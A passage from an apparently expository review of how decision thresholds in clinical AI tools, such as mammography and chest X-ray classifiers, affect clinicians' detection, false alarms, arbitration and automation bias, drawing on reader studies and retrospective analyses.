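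How far each criterion should move depends on the tool's threshold. In the invented hospital, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 14 (0.70/0.05) at the high threshold but by only 4.5 (0.90/0.20) at the low one. The absence of a flag divides the odds by 3.2 at the high threshold and by 8 at the low one. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the chance of disease in both groups, from 22% to 8% in flagged patients and from 0.64% to 0.25% in unflagged ones. A sensible clinician should then ask for more evidence of their own in both groups, which lowers both h1 and h0. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) prove this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* for a broad class of cases in which the person and the algorithm have independent information.

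Meyer and Kuchar's formulas give the results for an ideal clinician at the invented hospital. The calculation assumes a threshold probability of 5%, an unaided sensitivity of 80%, and clinical impressions that are normally distributed and independent of the tool's errors.

| | No tool | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | – | 97% | 93% |
| h0 | – | 65% | 50% |
| Assisted sensitivity | 80.0% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
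| Healthy patients sent for follow-up | 523 | 318 | 365 |

When the tool's sensitivity rises by 20 points, the sensitivity of even a clinician who uses it perfectly rises by only 1 point. The clinician finds two more patients but makes 47 more needless follow-ups, which is very slightly worse overall if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A fall in h1 and h0 therefore does not by itself show that the clinician is careless. At either threshold, the clinician still misses fewer patients and follows up fewer healthy ones with the tool than without it.

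Part of the limit on joint performance comes from reducing the tool's score to a flag. When the person and the alarm both have a d′ of 1, Meyer and Kuchar put the best combined d′ at about 1.3. It would be 1.41 if the person also saw how strong the tool's evidence was. This gain is the theoretical argument for showing a probability, but achieving it depends on the clinician combining that probability correctly with their own judgement.

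### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists who study alarms in cockpits and control rooms distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means taking no action while the alarm is silent. Strong compliance raises h1, while strong reliance lowers h0 because the operator stops checking for what the alarm has missed. In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance only on how often silence is correct.

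In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students who steered a cursor while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

Students whose alarm often sounded falsely still agreed with 93% of true alarms, but took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect alarm. Their overall detection was worse than with no alarm. They also steered worse while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge even though this alarm never missed a failure. Students whose alarm missed most failures knew not to rely on it, and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

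Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, obtained a similar result with 60 students searching blurred images for a digit. A red or green cue gave the tool's verdict before each image. The researchers measured compliance with red cues and reliance on green cues as shifts in the criterion from each student's unaided level. Students relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were correct but gave them no weight when 75% of red cues were correct, although 90% of green cues were correct in both conditions. Making green cues less accurate did not reduce compliance with red cues.

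These experiments cast doubt on one part of the illustrative example. A lower threshold gives clinicians better reason to trust the absence of a flag, but it also produces more false alarms, which may make them distrust the tool altogether. In that case h0 could rise, but assisted sensitivity would change little. With h1 at 85%, even an h0 of 80% gives an assisted sensitivity of only 84.5% at the low threshold.

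The students' tasks differ from medicine in two important ways. Half of the trials contained a target, so an alarm that was correct 75% of the time counted as poor, whereas the invented tool's flags are correct 8% of the time at its low threshold. Students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, but a clinician who dismisses a correct flag may not find out for years, or at all.

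Still, developers of clinical tools report the same problem with false alarms. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a program that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics. The program's developers found that clinicians might begin to ignore the alerts if the threshold for raising a problem was too low. In testing, some settings repeatedly set off red pop-ups that were clinically inappropriate.

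Fear of blame has the opposite effect. McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker for whom a mistake is worse if it went against the algorithm's recommendation. Suppose a clinician's threshold probability is 5%, but missing a disease after dismissing a flag feels twice as bad as an ordinary miss. The clinician will then act on a flagged patient once the probability of disease reaches 2.6%. This raises h1 but also causes more false alarms. In the model, such a distortion can make decisions worse than they would be with no recommendation, and under certain conditions the remedy is to flag fewer patients.

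People generally shift their criterion too little. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which participants gave too much weight to worthless aids and too little to accurate ones. The second error is known as automation neglect. In the study by Wiczorek and her co-authors, every group did worse than it would have done by simply following the cues.

### Rare diseases and sorted queues

Clinicians also adjust their criterion to how often they encounter a disease. In laboratory search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, and they stop searching sooner.

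Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect among breast radiologists at a large American hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening workload, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each mammogram was read by one of 14 radiologists, who did not know which cases were part of the study. Six of the 14 later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%.

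| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among healthy cases | 20% | 27% |

Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Some of the 50 cancers came from earlier mammograms that radiologists had originally read as normal, so the 30% is not an estimate of the hospital's usual miss rate.

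A shift in criterion probably does not explain the whole difference. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a shift that raised false alarms from 20% to 27% would have raised sensitivity from 70% to only about 77%, not the observed 88%. The laboratory readers may have searched more thoroughly, or some of the difference may be due to chance, because the numbers were small. Prevalence was also not the only difference between the settings, since the laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on them. Evans and her co-authors argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything.

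Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a similar gap in Sweden. Radiologists had originally found 61% of the cancers in a set of screening mammograms, with a specificity of 98%. When other radiologists read the same mammograms without software, in a list where half of the women had cancer, they found 81% of the cancers, with a specificity of 67%. The second group had no earlier images or patient histories, which may partly explain their lower specificity.

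A clinician can be right to use a stricter criterion for a rare disease. If the harms stay the same, the clinician should need stronger evidence at a prevalence of 1% than at 50%.

Sorting patients into queues by risk changes the prevalence in each queue. In the invented hospital, sorting at the high threshold would split a single queue into two, with prevalences of 22% and 0.64%. Sorting at the low threshold would give 8% and 0.25%. Al-Bazzaz and her co-authors expect radiologists to become more sensitive and less specific in a high-risk queue, and the reverse in a low-risk one. They believe the radiologists in their study gradually noticed how common cancer was and adjusted without realising it. If so, a tool that only sorts cases could change h1 and h0 without showing anyone a score. The overall effect could be beneficial, because most patients with the disease are in the high-risk queue.

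### Measurements that would test the theory

To test the theory, researchers need to measure h1 and h0 at two or more thresholds with the same clinicians, preferably assigning the threshold at random. They also need to measure the clinicians' false alarms, because a clinician can raise h1 simply by following up more patients.

Comparing h1 and h0 between thresholds cannot show whether clinicians changed their decisions, because lowering the threshold also changes which patients are in each group. Suppose clinicians ignore the tool. They find 122 of the 140 patients flagged at both thresholds, 28 of the 40 flagged only at the low one and 10 of the 20 flagged at neither. Lowering the threshold reduces h1 from 87% to 83% and h0 from 63% to 50%, although no decision has changed and assisted sensitivity stays at 80%. A good study would report detection separately for these three sets of patients,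 at each threshold and without the tool.

Hospitals could use such measurements to set thresholds. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models sepsis alerts for a physician assistant who can watch only a limited number of patients and does not always act on an alert. The model also includes the possibility that another clinician notices the patient without an alert. Given these factors, the algorithm with the larger area under the ROC curve is not always the better one to use. The researchers consulted a clinical collaborator to estimate operational quantities.

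The main obstacle is the number of patients needed. By the standard calculation, a study needs about 170 unflagged patients with the disease at each threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in h0 from 60% to 45%. The invented hospital has only 20 such patients per 10,000 patients at the low threshold, so it would have to assess about 85,000 people at that threshold. Detecting the difference between assisted sensitivities of 82.4% and 81.0% would take about 12,000 patients with the disease at each threshold. Researchers can reduce the workload by using a set of stored cases, half of them with the disease, but clinicians may then apply a different criterion from the one they use in the clinic.

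## Studies that replay different thresholds on archived cases

Researchers run a tool on archived images from patients whose outcomes they know, choose a threshold, and count the missed cases, the flags and the readings that staff would have had to do. They then change the threshold and count again. This lets them compare thresholds on the same patients without affecting anyone's care. Archives also contain many more patients with the disease than a clinic sees in a year.

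AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* reports that researchers in Los Angeles ran Transpara on 26,693 archived mammograms. When they flagged only elevated scores, sensitivity was 74.4% and 14.0% of examinations were flagged. Flagging intermediate scores as well raised these figures to 94.0% and 41.8%. Radiologists reading without the tool had found 88.6% of the cancers and called back 7.2% of the women. In the follow-up by Ambinder's group, only 3% of examinations were in the elevated category, so the same label can correspond to very different operating points.

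The sensitivity also depends on which patients count as having the disease. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a sensitivity of 91.3% for Google's mammography tool if only cancers found at the same screening round as the mammogram count. At the same threshold, the sensitivity is 54.1% if interval cancers and cancers found at the next round, three years later, also count. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the earlier mammogram.

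A tool can also flag a breast that has cancer but mark the wrong place. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, checked whether another tool marked the cancer itself. At a threshold of 10, it flagged 88.7% of the breasts with cancer and correctly marked 87.5% of the cancers. At 4.5, the figures were 92.1% and 90.9%.

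### A stopping rule for chest X-rays

Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, used two sets of images to choose thresholds. The first contained 563 chest X-rays, selected so that each abnormality was common enough to measure sensitivity against the judgement of six radiologists. The second set, 15,786 routine X-rays from one year at a university hospital, showed how often each threshold would raise an alert in ordinary work.

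The researchers lowered the threshold until gaining one more percentage point of sensitivity raised the share of routine X-rays with an alert by more than one point. They set separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients this way, then checked sensitivity on 400 of the routine X-rays, which another radiologist had read.

| | Default: sensitivity | Default: alerts | Tuned: sensitivity | Tuned: alerts |
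|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung, outpatients | 46.8% | 10.6% | 87.2% | 44.0% |
| Fluid around the lung, inpatients | 76.3% | 40.6% | 93.5% | 59.1% |
| Possible pneumonia, outpatients | 53.2% | 18.2% | 97.9% | 69.9% |
| Nodules, outpatients | 81.3% | 26.9% | 93.8% | 65.4% |
| Nodules, inpatients | 90.9% | 38.7% | 90.9% | 22.0% |

For inpatient nodules, the best threshold was higher than the manufacturer's, and it cut alerts by more than two-fifths without missing any of the 11 nodules in the check sample. The rule worked badly for outpatient nodules. It raised sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points (two more nodules out of 16) but raised alerts by 38.5 points. For possible pneumonia in outpatients, alerts also rose by more than one point for each point of sensitivity gained. A rule fitted to one set of images did not work reliably on another, although the check samples were small.

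The rule also implies how many false alarms are as harmful as one missed diagnosis. If sensitivity and alerts came from the same patients, it would give the same threshold as Youden's index, which sets the threshold probability equal to the prevalence. The radiologist saw a collapsed lung in 2.5% of the outpatients and 12.5% of the inpatients. Under the rule, missing a collapsed lung would therefore be as harmful as 39 false alarms in outpatients but only 7 in inpatients. Rudolph and his co-authors treat the resulting threshold as the lowest justifiable one. Lowering it further adds alerts that are less likely to be correct than an alert on an X-ray picked at random, but by net benefit they may still be worth raising if a miss is harmful enough.

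### One threshold on several machines

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial tool on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The tool scores each examination from 0 to 100, and the best single threshold by Youden's index was 23. At that threshold, the tool failed to flag 16 of the 115 cancers that the programme had found. Twelve of the 16 were on images from Philips machines, which produced a quarter of the mammograms. The tool failed to flag 36% of the cancers on Philips images, compared with 5% of those on Siemens and GE images.

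Scores on Philips images were lower overall. The median score for a cancer was 28 on Philips, 75 on Siemens and 74 on GE. A radiologist used to Siemens images could therefore be reassured by a score of 28 on a Philips image, even though that score was typical of cancers on Philips images.

Separate thresholds of 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens machines reduced the share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7%. The number of unflagged cancers fell only from 16 to 14, because the tool flagged four more cancers on Philips images but two fewer on Siemens images. Even with the Philips threshold, the tool did not flag 8 of the 33 Philips cancers. Blum and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to stop using such a tool on some machines. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, so performance on new patients could be worse.

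Machines from one maker can differ too. In the British evaluation, Google's tool flagged 6.3% of examinations from an older Hologic model and 10.9% from a newer one. When the researchers ran the tool silently at two London services in 2023, using thresholds based on images from 2016, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of examinations. After about two weeks they made the thresholds stricter, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had to base this change mainly on the number of flags, because they did not yet know which women had cancer. A hospital that adjusts a tool this way can control its workload but cannot tell how many cancers the stricter threshold will miss.

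The choice of product also matters. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of brain haemorrhage, adding one tool's findings raised the sensitivity of both human readers, but adding another's made no clear difference to either.

### Setting the threshold for the tool and reader together

When a tool replaces one of two radiologists, its threshold can be set to match the performance of either a single radiologist or the pair. Dembrower, Salim and colleagues (2023), in *Implications for downstream workload based on calibrating an artificial intelligence detection algorithm*, compared both approaches on Swedish mammograms, 1,684 of them from women with cancer. They weighted the data from healthy women to reproduce a realistic prevalence of cancer.

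| | Sensitivity | Examinations marked abnormal by either reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 78.6% | 6.1% |
| Radiologist and tool, with the tool matched to one radiologist | 82.4% | 12.6% |
| Radiologist and tool, matched to two radiologists | 78.6% | 7.0% |

If 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, the more sensitive setting flags about 3 more cancers per 10,000 women and gives about 560 more women an abnormal reading. These figures are from before arbitration, when another reader or a panel decides whether to call the woman back. The setting therefore improves detection only if the arbitrators agree with the tool about the 3 extra cancers.

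In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) included a form of arbitration in their study of 6,904 photographs of the retina from a hospital in Seoul. When the tool and one specialist disagreed about a photograph, a second specialist's verdict decided the result. The developers had set the thresholds on other images, aiming for sensitivities of 95%, 99% or 99.5%.

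Raising the target from 95% to 99.5% had the largest effect on age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina. The sensitivity of the whole workflow rose from 85.4% to 94.0% with one pair of specialists and from 92.1% to 97.3% with another. Specificity fell from about 99% to 97%, and human readings per image rose from 1.04–1.07 to 1.10–1.17. Sensitivity rose by 2.7 to 4.4 points for diabetic retinopathy and by 0.3 to 0.6 points for retinal vein occlusion, a blocked vein. Human readings for these two diseases stayed between 1.02 and 1.08 per image, compared with at least two for conventional double reading.

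At the 99% target, the specialists corrected most of the tool's false alarms but far fewer of its misses. The ranges show results for different pairs.

| | Macular degeneration | Diabetic retinopathy | Vein occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's own sensitivity | 92.9% | 93.1% | 99.4% |
| Tool's own specificity | 93.8% | 98.9% | 92.5% |
| False alarms corrected | 230–338 of 358 | 65–70 of 72 | 490–492 of 492 |
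| Misses corrected | 2–20 of 67 | 17–20 of 37 | 0–1 of 2 |

The workflow corrects the tool only when both specialists disagree with it. They often do when the eye is healthy, but the patients whom the tool misses tend to be hard for specialists to diagnose too. The tool also fell well short of its 99% sensitivity target for two of the three diseases, so choosing a threshold that reaches a target sensitivity in one group of patients doesn't guarantee the same sensitivity in another.

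The choice of specialists mattered as much as the threshold. One specialist diagnosed macular degeneration in 7.8% of images and another in 17.4%, when the true figure was 14.2%. With the two more cautious specialists, the workflow discarded roughly a tenth of the tool's correct flags for this disease, and its sensitivity was 84.2%, about the same as the specialists reached without the tool. However, Baek and colleagues only simulated the arbitration, by reusing verdicts that the specialists had recorded without seeing the tool's output, so the result was a majority vote among three independent opinions.

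### Removing low scores from the queue

A classifier used as a gate-keeper clears examinations that score below a rule-out threshold, and no human reads them. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, propose three ways to count the cancers this would miss. The gross count includes every cancer among the cleared examinations. The net count leaves out those that radiologists had also missed. The adjusted count also subtracts cancers that radiologists might newly find among the remaining examinations, because they would have fewer to read and a larger share would contain cancer.

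The researchers applied the method to 114,229 American mammograms, of which 864 came from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They used risk scores from an open-source model called Mirai.

| | Remove scores up to 0.05 | Remove scores up to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations removed | 36% | 75% |
| Cancers removed (gross count) | 49 | 223 |
| Removed cancers that radiologists had found (net count) | 30 | 141 |
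| Cancers that radiologists had missed among the rest | 129 | 66 |
| Extra misses if radiologists now find 30% of those (adjusted count) | 0 | 121 |

Youden's index selects a threshold of 0.20. At that threshold, radiologists could not make up for the lost cancers even if they found all 66 that they had previously missed. At a threshold of 0.05, they would make up for the lost cancers by finding 23% of the 129 that they had previously missed.

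Bernstein and colleagues offer the 30% improvement only as an illustration, and it may be optimistic. Removing the lowest-scoring examinations at a threshold of 0.05 raises the share with cancer only from 0.76% to 1.1%. Evans and her co-authors measured their improvement across a much larger change, from about 1% to 50%. The lower threshold would, however, have spared 2,444 healthy women from being called back.

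### Learning when to defer

A tool can also classify the clear cases, both positive and negative, and leave the rest to clinicians. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed a system that classified mammograms when its certainty was high and referred the others to a radiologist. This requires two cut-offs on the score, with the uncertain cases between them.

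In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) developed CoDoC, a system that learns which cases to refer to clinicians. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC learns from archived cases that include the diagnostic tool's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. At each score, it estimates whether the tool or the clinicians are more likely to be right, with a setting for the relative weight of sensitivity and specificity. It accepts the tool's result at scores where the tool has the advantage and defers to clinicians at the others.

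Searching directly for the best cut-offs is unreliable because an archive contains few patients with the disease. Many pairs of cut-offs can perform equally well on those patients but differently on new ones. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which gives a definite range of scores in which to defer to the clinician.

On archived mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of them with cancer, double reading with arbitration had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. CoDoC with deferral to double reading reached 71.0% and 95.1% at one setting, and 68.3% and 96.9% at another. The developers estimated that it could cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved specificity with three of five commercial tools. With the other two, no deferral rule based on their scores could have produced a significant improvement.

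These results depend on clinicians making the same decisions as before. In practice they would see only the cases that CoDoC passed to them, and they might judge a case differently if they knew that CoDoC had abstained. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as hypothetical when it announced CoDoC.

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, took account of the model's uncertainty when diagnosing fluid around the lung, which cut the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36% with the same F1. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) applies deferral between two language models instead of between a tool and a clinician. The model that receives the deferred text is not always the better one, so the system must learn when deferring will help. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey, describes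 a newer system that sends uncertain cases to a person along with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. The survey lists hospitals' human-only workflows, which are resistant to change, as one obstacle to wider use.

### When arbitrators make new decisions

Studies with live arbitration provide a check on these replays. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran an AI tool alongside routine double reading for 10,889 Scottish women. It flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not called back. Senior readers reviewed these flags and called back 55 of the women, which led to the detection of 11 cancers. A stricter threshold would have raised only 896 of the flags, which accounted for 45 of the call-backs and 10 of the cancers. The other 449 flags yielded one cancer. But this comparison reuses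 decisions that the reviewers made while working through all 1,345 flags. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that such simulations assume changes in workload do not affect readers' performance.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, collected new arbitration decisions on archived cases. After exclusions, they analysed 45,602 of 50,000 women from two London screening centres. One arm used two human readers' original decisions. The other kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with Google's tool, at a threshold tuned for each centre. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every case that either reading had marked for call-back.

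Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. They saw the mammograms, any images from the previous round and the earlier readers' opinions. In the tool's arm they also saw boxes around suspicious areas, but no score. The researchers followed the women's records for 39 months and counted 723 cancers.

| | Two readers: before arbitration | Two readers: after | Reader and tool: before arbitration | Reader and tool: after |
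|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the reader and tool had flagged 70 more cancers than the two readers, or 17% more. After arbitration, the difference was 9 cancers, or 3%, which could be due to chance. The British evaluation of the same tool had simulated replacing the second reader at five services and predicted a 17.7% increase in detection where every proposed call-back goes to arbitration. It counted the cancers that would reach arbitration or further tests, but could not determine how many of them arbitrators would dismiss.

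Assuming that arbitrators accept a fixed share of correct flags would also have overestimated how many cancers remained flagged with the reader and tool. The two readers flagged 51 interval and next-round cancers, and 21 of these (41%) remained flagged after arbitration. The reader and tool flagged 124, and 31 (25%) remained flagged. If arbitrators had accepted 41% of these flags too, about 51 of the 124 would have remained.

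Arbitrators overruled the tool on 93 cancers it had flagged: 13 found at the original screen, 28 interval cancers and 52 found at the next round. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these cases. The tool had marked the wrong place in 36, so dismissing its flag was often reasonable. It had marked only the cancer in 24, and the cancer along with other areas in 20. The remaining 4 cases had more than one cancer, and the tool had marked only one correctly in each.

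Earlier images may explain some of the other dismissals. They were available for 75% of the 93 cases, compared with about half of all cases arbitrated in the tool's arm. An area that looked unchanged since the last round could have reassured the arbitrators, who knew that the tool did not use earlier images. The arbitrators also could not tell whether a box had barely passed the threshold or had a very high score. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box.

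The tool flagged 3,124 healthy women, and arbitrators correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them. Accepting every flag would have added these 2,307 women to the false positives. There were 53% more arbitrations than with two readers, but the researchers estimated that total reading time would fall by 40%.

Because arbitrators knew which opinion was the tool's, the experiment cannot show whether they rejected correct flags because they distrusted the tool or because the additional cancers were difficult to judge. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used such software before, and the arbitrators' decisions did not affect any patient. Each centre used a single threshold. A stricter one would send fewer cases to arbitration, and arbitrators might accept more of the correct flags, but testing that would require them to read the cases again at the new threshold.

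## Reader experiments: how the tool's errors change what clinicians miss

In most reader studies, clinicians assess stored cases with known diagnoses, once without the tool and once with it. The unaided reading helps researchers tell whether clinicians missed a diagnosis because the tool falsely reassured them or because the case was difficult.

### Better than the clinician, but rarely better than the tool

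Saying that a tool helps can mean that the clinician does better with it than without it or, by a stricter standard, that the two together do better than either alone. The first standard is enough for a hospital that will keep a clinician in charge regardless. Comparing the pair with the tool alone shows whether the clinician's judgement adds anything to the tool's.

There is fairly good evidence that clinicians miss fewer cancers when they use a tool. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 reader studies of X-rays, CT and MRI. With a tool, sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. The rise in sensitivity means that clinicians missed 21 of every 100 patients with cancer instead of 33. However, the studies varied so much that Zhao and colleagues could not rule out that the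 overall gain in accuracy was due to chance. They also had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies they reviewed.

An older review by Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems* (2021), is less favourable. It covered 37 studies published up to May 2019. Of the 107 results with a significance test, 54 improved with the tool, 4 got worse and 49 showed no clear change. Sensitivity and specificity usually stayed the same. The most consistent effect was that clinicians agreed with one another more often. In the six studies that used a typical mix of patients and gave clinicians the usual clinical information, 16 of 20 results showed no difference. Tools have improved since 2019, but there is reason for caution about newer results too, because the tools helped less often in those six studies than in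 the rest.

The second comparison comes mainly from research across many fields, including medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the program alone and the two together. Their second analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), used AI agents to search for the studies and extract the results. It covers only generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and excludes simple predictive models.

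| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
| Type of AI | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with a program did better than about 74% of people without one. The negative figures mean that, on average, a person and a program together did worse than the better of the two alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis allowed this comparison.

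*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), by Peng Liu and co-authors, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI tools improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and tools together rarely achieved the full benefit of combining their strengths (abstract reproduced in Fitton, 2025). *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, reports that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone.

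The benefit of combining people with a program depends largely on which is more accurate alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, a program 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the program was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with its help, which was still less accurate than the program alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore advice.

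*High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which 30 readers assessed 120 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer. They then read the X-rays again with either a more or a less accurate tool, without knowing that there were two. The more accurate tool raised sensitivity from 53% to 63% and specificity from 88% to 94%, while the less accurate one improved neither.

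Chang Min Park, who led the study, concluded that a tool helps only if it performs at least as well as the reader. The bird experiment is a counterexample. In the 2024 analysis, people who were better than the program still gained from it on average, but in the 2026 analysis such people showed no clear gain. A weaker tool can help someone who knows where it fails, but a radiologist who has just started using it has had little chance to learn that.

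### When the tool is usually right

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) gave 13 clinicians 100 photographs of eardrums and asked whether each showed a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later, the clinicians assessed the same photographs in a new order, with a program's diagnosis beside each one. The program was right on 95% of the photographs and was much more accurate than the clinicians.

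| | Correct alone | Correct with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% |

Over 1,300 readings, the clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. Missed diagnoses fell sharply, mostly among the clinicians who had missed the most. The junior residents' sensitivity rose from 67% to 87%. Their sensitivity for myringitis (an inflamed eardrum), which the clinicians assessed separately, rose from 21% to 60%.

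Even the 46 losses overstate the harm. In 33 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis already matched the program's, so the advice cannot explain the change. Yi and her co-authors attribute these reversals to ordinary variation between readings. Their counts imply that clinicians dropped about 4% of the correct diagnoses that the program supported. A researcher who compared only the first and second readings would wrongly attribute all 33 reversals to the tool.

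The other 13 losses came when the program contradicted a correct diagnosis. That seldom happened, but when it did, clinicians abandoned the correct answer at least 28% of the time. They rejected the program's diagnosis 104 times and were right only 33 times. No group matched the program's 95%.

The photographs favoured the program. They came from the hospital where the program was trained, and they included only images on which two specialists agreed, which would have removed many difficult cases. None showed an entirely healthy ear. Every clinician also worked unaided first, so some of the improvement could be due to learning.

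Radiologists reading mammograms already perform better without a tool, so they have less to gain from one. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With the tool, average sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, or about 50 more cancers found in 900 readings of mammograms with cancer. Specificity rose from 89.0% to 91.1%. Either change could be due to chance, but the area under the ROC curve clearly improved, from 0.93 to 0.97.

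The researchers also tracked the radiologists' eyes. With the tool, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Gommers and her colleagues call this a more efficient search, which it is as long as the tool marks the right places.

### Moving towards the tool's operating point

In the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists found fewer cancers with a commercial tool than without it. Three breast radiologists shared the reading of 758 mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital, half of them from women with cancer. Two of the three read each examination, and a pair discussed any that either reader had marked. Six weeks later they repeated the procedure with the tool. An earlier study had chosen the tool's threshold of 40 to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

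| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 379 | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Healthy women called back, of 379 | 124 (33%) | 53 (14%) |
| Average reading time | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

With the tool, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. After seeing the tool's output, they changed a reading from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive only 6 times. Of these reversals, 161 concerned images they had considered only moderately suspicious. They were right in 107 of those cases and dismissed a cancer in the other 54. They were more likely to dismiss a subtle sign, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than a clear one, such as calcium deposits.

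Al-Bazzaz and her co-authors interpret this as a drift towards the tool's operating point. The tool's threshold suited a population where cancer is rare. In their interpretation, the radiologists had adjusted to a list full of cancers, and seeing the tool's verdicts moved them back towards how they would read in ordinary screening. The researchers distinguish this drift from a second kind of automation bias, in which a clinician copies both the tool's misses and its false alarms. They argue that the drift could even be useful, because it would make radiologists' decisions more alike and could reduce false alarms among women at low risk.

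Signal detection theory supports part of this interpretation. With the tool, the radiologists called back 14% of the healthy women and found 75% of the cancers. Under the theory's usual assumptions, they would have found only about 60% at that callback rate without the tool's help. The tool therefore seems to have helped them tell cancer from healthy tissue, but also made them less willing to call women back. They found fewer cancers because this reluctance had the larger effect. If they had still called back 33% of the healthy women, as they did without the tool, they might have found about 90% of the cancers.

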